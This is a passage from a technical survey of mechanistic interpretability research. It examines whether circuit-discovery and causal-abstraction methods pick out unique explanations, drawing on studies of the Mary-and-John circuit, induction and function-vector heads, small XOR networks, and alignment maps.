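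The hypothesis being tested constrains some of these choices. Miller and colleagues argue that if a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections at particular words, the test should remove connections at those words. For the Mary-and-John circuit, that test gave a typical score well over 100%, while the 87% came from a test that fits the hypothesis less well. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit's good average arises partly because overshoots on some sentences cancel undershoots on others. However, Miller and colleagues were re-scoring a circuit that Wang and colleagues had already found. They say a different method might have led to different connections, but their direct evidence that the method changes which parts belong comes from the compiled toy models.

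The same heads can get different labels when the task changes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that part of the circuit carries out a more general procedure, copying from a list of possible options. A head labeled a "Name Mover" may therefore move names only because the researchers chose a task in which the options were names.

Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the prompts but keeping what most people would call the same task. For example, some variants had three people instead of two, or used the passive voice instead of the active. They found a circuit for each variant and then tested it on another variant. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One task was to read which object is in which box and then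 say what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A researcher who puts all the variants into one dataset wouldn't notice this. To demonstrate, Rai and colleagues mixed two clearly different tasks, adding numbers and finding objects in boxes, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

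| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly a collection of connections from the two single-task circuits, although by this test it looks like an excellent account of a single capacity. Only 28% of its connections appeared in both single-task circuits, and 2% appeared in neither. Rai and colleagues propose first grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. The analyst no longer assumes that every example of a task works the same way, but still supplies the pool of examples and the score. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses that still need testing.

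### Which heads matter for learning from a prompt?

Language models can pick up a task from their prompt without changing their weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model may continue with "small". Researchers call this in-context learning, and they have proposed each of two kinds of attention head as its main cause.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came after it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared a page ago, it helps to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined these heads by this narrow copying behaviour and then argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The usual measure of prediction is the loss, which is higher the less probability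 the model gave to the token that actually came next. So the score is

$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses at those two positions.

The rival candidates are function-vector heads. Researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and then add the averages together. Inserting this sum into the model can make it perform the task on a prompt with no examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some of these heads attend to the example answers in a prompt, like an induction head might, but don't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

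Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. The induction score measures how much a head attends to the right place in a random sequence that repeats. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the example answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then ablated the top-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten worked examples per prompt.

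Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap widened in larger models. Removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random heads, but heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so some of the induction heads removed were also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with over a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

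When they measured $D$ instead, the ranking reversed, and in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced $D$ more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. They had changed only the prompts and the score, keeping the same weights, heads and method of removal. Both scores had been called in-context learning.

Part of the first result follows from how Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads. They picked function-vector heads for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, then tested them on the same kind of prompt. They used different tasks for the two steps, which guards against picking heads that happen to suit particular tasks. They picked induction heads by where the heads attend, which doesn't guarantee any effect. The reversal is better evidence than either ranking alone because it shows that the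 induction heads do have an effect on something else.

A newer experiment suggests why the ranking reverses. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in three models of up to 3 billion parameters, and also measured the loss at each position. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in a text, and the increase then stayed roughly constant. Removing induction heads raised the loss by an amount that grew through the text. Since $D$ is a difference, an increase that is equal at both positions cancels out, as these invented numbers show.

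| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Without induction heads | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

In this example, the model predicts text worst at both positions without its function-vector heads, yet by the measure $D$ those heads contribute nothing. The ordinary model that Kapl and colleagues tested behaved somewhat similarly. Removing function-vector heads harmed its predictions more, even for late tokens, but removing induction heads reduced $D$ more. In their other two models, removing induction heads eventually did more harm to late-token predictions as well. One of those models had grown during training by duplicating its own layers, and the other ran some layers twice. All three had trained on the same text in the same order, so the answer depends on how the network is built as well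 as on which score the analyst chooses.

On some tasks, induction heads can even be indispensable. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial sequences of tokens. Setting the induction heads' outputs to zero left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performing at chance, while removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. Without its induction heads, a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still did better than chance.

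The choice of task can also determine whether a head supports or suppresses the right answer. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave small models pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is over 7", and asked for the next label. Some heads supported the right label and others suppressed it. In a 410-million-parameter model, removing the suppressing heads made the right label more likely. But on an antonym task, removing the same heads sharply lowered the score of the right answer.

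Even on one set of prompts, removing components can improve one score and worsen another. For rules based on divisibility, removing both groups of heads from that model lowered the right label's average advantage over the wrong one but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. This can happen because accuracy counts only how many answers are right, so small improvements can correct many answers that were narrowly wrong, while a few large losses pull down the average advantage. The model's original accuracy was poor for a task with only two possible answers, so these heads explain a weak ability at best.

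### What capacity did the experiment measure?

If the choice of task matters this much, it helps to know when a model has a capability at all. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, such as a particular wording of the questions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is "trying". An evaluator first has to fix the set of questions and the standard for success, and then the background conditions.

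A model is "trying" to do a task, in the very thin sense meant here, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. To test this, an evaluator changes the input. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the user has told the model to answer "57" whatever the question, changing 23 to 24 does not change the answer. In that case the right answer was a coincidence, and the components that produced it do not count as components for addition.

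The same test raises the question of which capacity the Mary-and-John circuit explains. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary having a good day just before the one in which John gives away a bottle of milk. If the capacity is naming the recipient, the answer should stay the same, because Mary's good day doesn't affect who gets the milk. If the capacity is finding the name that isn't repeated, neither name fits, because both now appear twice. GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23% of these cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The model was usually right, so it doesn't simply discard every repeated name, but it isn't just tracking the recipient either. Both descriptions give the same answer on the original prompts, so success on them couldn't show which capacity the 26 heads explained.

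In-context learning has the opposite problem because one name covers two measures. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a measure of an ability is more trustworthy if it agrees with other measures of the same ability. Accuracy on prompts with examples and the fall in loss over a text give different results for which heads matter, which suggests that they measure two abilities. Yin and Steinhardt recommend giving these separate names. That removes much of the conflict, but the 2022 claim was that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, and the ablations count against it for learning from examples in larger models.

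Harding and Sharadin admit that behaviour won't always show what a model's output is directed at, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model. This risks circularity, because a researcher has to say what a circuit is for before looking for it. In practice, a researcher can use the description of the circuit to correct the description of the task, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues thought of repeating Mary's name because their circuit relied on detecting repeats, and the result showed that "naming the recipient" had overstated the model's capacity.

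### Could different circuits be the same mechanism?

However, two circuits can differ in their connections and still do the same thing. Changing the prompts may therefore change the list of components without changing a less detailed explanation of the network.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to produce "D". They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran an automated search three times for each condition on each of five models, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger, so the models appeared to handle rare and common tokens in different ways.

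The researchers then tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. The connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. They could also swap internal activity between bands without disrupting the copying. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure but worked across bands.

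A test that finds no difference might just be insensitive, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given another. This time the method found separate mechanisms. It could still miss an advantage below about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, and it didn't test for specialisation at particular positions in the text or inside a component.

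The level of detail also matters when a circuit is tested. Many studies test at a coarser level by keeping every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, including connections that the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which means a circuit can pass because of connections it isn't supposed to contain.

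So the reply holds for copying. Rai and colleagues' results support this, since all nine of their pairs of sequence-completion variants had circuits that worked in both directions. The reply holds less well for the Mary-and-John task, where the circuits worked in both directions for only 3 of 21 pairs and in neither direction for 4. A circuit that works in only one direction could be a more general version of the other, or the two could merely overlap.

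Researchers can always make two circuits into one by describing them more coarsely, so a coarser description needs its own evidence. The mixed circuit for addition and boxes was faithful to both tasks, but nobody would conclude that the tasks share a mechanism. Showing that a circuit works across conditions is better evidence, because two circuits that are merely combined fail that test. Induction heads and function-vector heads could both be described as "heads that use the prompt", but that description wouldn't predict which ability suffers when someone removes only one kind.

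## If the task is fixed, do the tests pick out one circuit?

Researchers can give different answers without disagreeing if they study different tasks or describe one circuit at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit's wiring diagram and any coarser description that still predicts its output both count as interpretations of it. Two answers conflict only when they address the same question and are judged by the same standards.

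*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* looks for such conflicts. It counts two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Some researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. Others write down an algorithm and then search for it in the network. Both approaches have to identify where the computation happens and what it is, so uniqueness can fail at four points, two in each approach.

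### Every explanation of a tiny network

To check all four, the researchers needed networks small enough to try every possibility. They trained one to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that the inputs aren't both 1 (NAND, short for "not and").

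| A | B | OR | NAND | XOR (both OR and NAND are 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first looked for circuits by trying every way of deleting neurons and connections and running what was left as its own network. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR without error. For each neuron in those 85, they then looked for logic gates that matched its activity. They found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

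A second network trained on XOR shows how one neuron can get two labels. In one of its circuits, a neuron is most active when neither input is 1 and least active when both are. The researchers read low activity as 0 and high activity as 1, so the label depends on where they set the cut-off.

| Inputs that are 1 | Neuron's activity | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
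| One | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND | NOR ("neither") |

A neighbouring neuron follows the same pattern, so we can label the first neuron NAND and its neighbour NOR, or the other way round. Both interpretations work because XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. This circuit has 24 interpretations, but some of the conflict between them comes from allowing only two values. If we allow three, we can say the neuron tracks how many inputs are 1, and both labels follow from that.

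To start from an algorithm instead, the researchers matched each of its gates to one or more neurons and tested the match by swapping values. Suppose the input is (0, 0), and we give OR the value it would have on (1, 0). OR changes from 0 to 1 and NAND is still 1, so the algorithm now outputs 1. If a certain neuron plays the part of OR, giving it the activity it has on (1, 0) should make the network output 1 as well. The score for a match is

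$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pairs of inputs for which the two outputs agree}}{4 \times 4}$$

because any of the four inputs can supply the value and any can receive it.

In the first network, the researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In the second, they tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted, in 12 placements. Two of those four barely differ, because "OR and NAND" is logically the same as "not (AND or NOR)", with the intermediate 0s and 1s swapped. The difference in location is more substantial, because OR fitted either of two neurons, and swapping the activity of either one alone always gave the predicted output.

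When the researchers widened the two middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

### Two circuits with little in common

Nobody can try every circuit in a language model, but a search can look for a second circuit that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this mainly in GPT-2 small. They call a circuit $C$ faithful, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

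$$\text{accuracy}(C) \geq \text{accuracy}(\text{full model}) - \varepsilon$$

They measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either:

$$\text{overlap}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

A model shows "strong" non-uniqueness on a task if two faithful circuits have an overlap far below 1.

Their search learns an on/off switch for every connection, with a penalty for each one left on, and connections that are off carry zero. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its connections. On the Mary-and-John task, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the model's total. Both always preferred the right name. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections found in either circuit, or 4.1%. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.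 On several grammar tasks and one Python task, the overlaps were between 5.1% and 11.0%. After 20 searches on the Mary-and-John task, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, while 7,382 appeared in at least one.

The penalty accounts for part of the difference. Two searches that differed only in their random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. But the penalty is meant to show that very different circuits exist, and searches using it found them.

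It is less clear that the intact model uses these circuits. Chen and colleagues think such circuits are all active in normal operation, but they tested each one with about 96% of the model's connections set to zero, which never happens in normal use. The search also adjusted about 32,500 switches until the remaining network got the answers right, so it may have built a working circuit rather than found an existing one.

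Their smallest circuit has three connections, running from the input through the first MLP to a single attention head and then to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. In the intact model, this head is one of Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The circuit removes the information that determines where the head attends, so the head probably attends to every word about equally. It would then lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. The full model, where the head does receive this information, may get the right answer by a different method.

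A circuit could also matter in the intact model without fully explaining how the model does the task. When Chen and colleagues removed either of the two large circuits, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the first left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, so either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the connections outside both circuits interfere when the first is gone.

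Similar evidence suggests that the three connections in the smallest circuit form a shared core. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When the researchers barred the search from using all three, it couldn't find a good circuit for the whole task, but it could when they treated sentences that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary" as separate tasks. So whether the circuits share a core depends on what counts as one task.

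Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect ties. A model with $E$ removable parts has $2^E$ possible circuits, and a test with limited precision can distinguish only a limited number of outcomes. If there are more circuits than outcomes, some circuits must tie. But the number of outcomes grows with the length of the test. Even if each score could take only two distinguishable values, $D$ scores would allow $2^D$ outcomes, so the argument works only if $D$ is smaller than $E$. The proof counts each head and MLP as one removable part, so $E$ is 156 in GPT-2 small, and a test that gives one score for each of 156 sentences is too long to guarantee a tie. Counting individual connections, as the experiments do, would raise the limit to about 32,500 scores. The argument shows only that some circuits match each other, and it assumes that they also match the full model.

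### Noise or rival circuits?

Two searches can also disagree simply because they used too little data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. A connection's effect varies from sentence to sentence, so a search averages it over the sampled sentences and keeps the connections with the largest averages. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often larger than the mean with the fast approximation that researchers often use instead.

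Suppose that two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a search can keep only one. The weaker connection will have the higher measured average almost 40% of the time with 100 sentences, but less than 1% of the time with 10,000. More data solves this problem, but if either connection could do the job, no amount of data would show that only one of them does.

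The researchers drew 100 new samples from each dataset, allowing repeats, and used each sample to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits overlapped by 56% on average. But many of them were poor circuits. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, and two circuits that both fail to reproduce a model aren't rival explanations of it.

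A better candidate for a real conflict comes from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. Méloux and colleagues kept the data the same but changed how they combined the scores and what they replaced the model's activity with. One version of the search found a circuit with 28 connections and another found one with 10, with only three in common. The two circuits differed from the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. More data might not settle the disagreement, since the two searches combine the effects differently. Méloux and colleagues say that unstable results are consistent with non-uniqueness but don't prove it.

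### Stable circuits and specific circuits

We could find the same circuit every time and still learn little about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John task and science exam questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the examples.

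They then measured consistency, the share of each example's list that the task's circuit covers, and specificity, how much more accuracy on a task falls after ablating its own circuit than after ablating other tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 50 points and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 20 on average, the gap is 30 points.

| Parts | Consistency | Specificity gap |
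|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were stable, but removing a task's own circuit did hardly more harm than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. Some of these parts may be needed for a task without carrying it out, like a computer's power supply. Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable explanation, that models reuse the same operations for many tasks and generalise better because of it. In that case the shared parts are worth studying, but naming them after one task would be misleading.

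Neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's neurons usually harmed that task much more than the others, but those neurons were only a small part of what mattered for any particular example. Perhaps some tasks have no single circuit at this level of detail. Science questions, for instance, draw on many different facts. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

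The choice of method could matter more than the choice of task. For heads and MLPs, two ways of estimating importance found circuits for the same task that overlapped by 23% on average, while one of those methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 56% on average.

### Are the rivals parts of one explanation?

If a network has redundant parts, like the two kidneys in Cummins's example, several circuits can each be enough to perform the task, so it is a mistake to call any one of them *the* circuit.

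An experiment on small groups of neurons supports this reply. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activity with activity from a question that asks only for the first step. This usually made the model prefer "Simba", while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For some of the questions where replacing the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

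The neurons' effects roughly added up, which explains much of this. Imagine that each of the 12 neurons moves the score by 1 and the answer changes at 4. Any four neurons will do, so there are 495 smallest groups, but one sentence describes them all: every neuron contributes 1, and the total has to reach 4. If the answer changes only at 7, two groups can't avoid sharing a neuron, because there are only 12. The results fit this picture. Separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 answers the models were less sure of, but for only 4 of the 13 they were surer of. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.)

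Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in their copying experiment. In their largest model, repeated searches on the same type of input found circuits that overlapped by only 38.5% on average. Across their models, 57% to 82% of the connections common to all types of input appeared in every repeated search, compared with 1% to 2% of those specific to one type. That suggests a stable core, plus other connections that a search could include or leave out. But this won't always be true. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the analyst's choices and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

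If a network has redundant circuits, several different circuits can each be enough to produce the same behaviour. But if two proposed algorithms predict different results for an experiment nobody has run, at least one of them must be wrong, even if the network is redundant.

Stricter tests can rule out some rivals. Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, not just prefer the right name. The lowest overlap between any two Mary-and-John circuits then rose from 6% to 34%. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a toy network, describes several circuits that did equally well on tests of whether they were sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. A test of what the rest of the network could do without each circuit singled out one set of neurons, but several ways of connecting those neurons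 still did equally well.

Proof can replace sampling in some cases. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image models with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs. The algorithms also guarantee that the circuits are minimal in various senses, but a minimal circuit need not be unique. In the example with 12 neurons, all 495 groups of four are minimal, since none would work with a neuron missing.

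Results from tiny networks might still overstate the problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations than networks trained on one, at least up to four gates, and language models learn far more than four tasks. But larger networks had more explanations, and a network that told handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. The experiments on GPT-2 and other language models are also evidence that rival circuits aren't limited to small networks. The evidence here for rival algorithms comes mostly from networks with a handful of neurons, and the number of algorithms that fit a network depends on how freely the analyst may match the algorithms' variables to the network's activity.

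## Can any algorithm be read into any network?

Researchers who start from an algorithm have to match its variables to a network's activity before they can test whether the network uses it. They may miss an algorithm the network uses if the matching rules are too strict, or find algorithms it doesn't use if the rules are too loose.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the approach with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. Two matching shapes and two matching faces get a "yes". So do two different shapes and two different faces, because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is "no". One natural theory of how to solve the puzzle has three steps:

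1. Check whether the first pair matches, and record 1 or 0 as $B_1$.
2. Check whether the second pair matches, and record 1 or 0 as $B_2$.
3. Answer "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

Each step is an XNOR gate, the opposite of XOR, so it gives 1 when its two inputs are equal.

The theory also predicts what would happen if we changed an intermediate value. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". If we changed $B_1$ from 1 to 0, the two records would be equal and the answer would become "yes". If a network follows these steps, changing some part of its activity should have the same effect. Researchers usually test this with an interchange intervention, in which they give $B_1$ the value it would have on another input and replace the activity in the corresponding part of the network with its activity on that input.

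An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some translation between the two, corresponding interventions always have corresponding effects:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$. The function $\tau$ translates the network's activity into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

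### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues wrote out a network with a simple translation. It takes four numbers, two for each pair, and inputs of 0 and 1 are enough to show how it works. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The first layer has four neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

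If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatch. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)-0.99p-0.99q\big)$$

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything higher means "no". The last two weights have to be negative because with +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, which would wrongly mean "no".

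| Input | First layer | Second layer | Output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01, "no" | $B_1=1$, $B_2=0$, "no" |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, "no" | $B_1=0$, $B_2=1$, "no" |
| (1, 1, 0, 1), with $B_1$ from (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, "yes" | $B_1=0$, $B_2=0$, "yes" |

For the last row, we match $B_1$ to the first two neurons and copy their activity from the second input into a run on the first input. The network changes its answer to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The network originally answered "no" to both inputs, so this "yes" can't have been copied from the second.

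A worse translation would fail this test. Suppose we map $B_1$ to the first neuron alone. On the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the first pair doesn't match, but only the second neuron responds, and the first stays at 0. Copying the first neuron's value into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1) therefore changes nothing, and the network still outputs "no" where the algorithm outputs "yes".

### Searching for a translation

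Training rarely produces a network whose neurons match an algorithm's variables so neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned the pairs puzzle, but no set of its neurons matched the algorithm's variables. The algorithm did match the network after researchers rotated the space of neuron activity, so that they could swap directions instead of neurons.

A function that re-describes a layer in this way is an alignment map, written $\phi$. It turns the layer's activity into a new list of the same length, and it must be reversible. The researcher assigns some entries of the new list to $B_1$, swaps those entries between two inputs, and converts the result back into neuron activity:

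$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{B_1},\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\,\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ is the activity on the input being run, and $h_{\text{source}}$ is the activity on the input that supplies the new value.

In the invented example with two neurons, half their sum tracked tense and half their difference tracked questions, so let $\phi$ compute those two numbers. It converts the activity for a past-tense statement from (2, 2) to (2, 0), and the activity for a present-tense question from (2, −2) to (0, 2). If we replace the second entry of the statement's list with the question's, we get (2, 2). Converting back gives neuron activity of (4, 0), which is the activity for a past-tense question. This changes the statement into a question and keeps the tense, which we couldn't have done by swapping the activity of either neuron alone.

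Nobody has to guess the right map. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger developed with other co-authors, learns it from examples. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of entries for each variable, and keeps the network's weights fixed. Training then adjusts $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\sum_{n}\log p_\phi\big(y_n \mid x_n,\ \text{swap}_n\big)$$

where $y_n$ is the algorithm's answer after the $n$th swap and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the network gives the same answer after the corresponding swap. The final score is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree, as it was for the XOR networks. Researchers call it interchange intervention accuracy and measure it on swaps that they held back from training.

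Training rewards $\phi$ only for producing the algorithm's answers. Researchers take a high score as evidence that the network follows the algorithm, but a sufficiently flexible $\phi$ might produce those answers whatever the network does.

### Why a flexible enough map always works

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. If the map may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

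1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activity in a layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Its neurons can be matched to the variables in the order the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
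5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The theorem covers only interventions that use values the network or algorithm would have on actual inputs, possibly after other such interventions. Researchers normally test interventions of this kind.

The proof turns $\phi$ into a huge lookup table. There are more real numbers than items on any list, so $\phi$ can give every pattern of activity its own code number and put a code for that pattern in every entry of the new list. A single entry then identifies the whole input, which is enough to work out the value of any variable in the algorithm.

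Now suppose we replace the list's entry for $B_1$ with the code from the second input and keep the first input's codes for all the other entries. This mixture never arises in normal use, so we are free to decide which activity it stands for. We find the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap and choose an activity that leads the network to the same answer. By the third assumption, there is such an activity, and because small enough changes to it don't alter the top answer, there are infinitely many. We can therefore give every mixture a different activity, which keeps the map reversible.

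In this construction, the map contains the information about which answer the algorithm would give, and the network only has to turn the chosen activity into an answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting and note that the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. The proof also treats activity as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. The practical question is what happens with maps that people can train.

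### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the pairs puzzle, with four numbers describing each object. It answered more than 99% of examples correctly. They then tried three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best sets to swap. The linear map can rotate or reflect the space of activity. The non-linear map is a neural network whose computation can be reversed.

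The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, an algorithm that records both $B_1$ and $B_2$ and one that records only $B_1$ fitted the earlier layers much better than the third. This difference, which might suggest that the network computes these variables early and then discards them, disappeared with the non-linear map, where both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer.

A third algorithm copies the first object unchanged and does the rest of the puzzle in one step. Its score stayed near 50% with all three maps, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no task. This looks like an exception to the theorem, but Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activity among 1.28 million samples, in ten separate checks. The information about the first object therefore seemed to be present, but it was hard to extract. In the third layer, the closest inputs with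 the same values of $B_1$ and $B_2$ were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different values. In the original inputs, they were only about twice as close.

The non-linear map scored over 99% on its training examples for this algorithm when there were only 1,000 of them, but stayed below about 55% when there were 1.28 million. The most likely explanation is that the map wasn't powerful enough to contain the huge table that the proof needs. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That argument applies only to this algorithm, because the same kind of map learned the other two easily.

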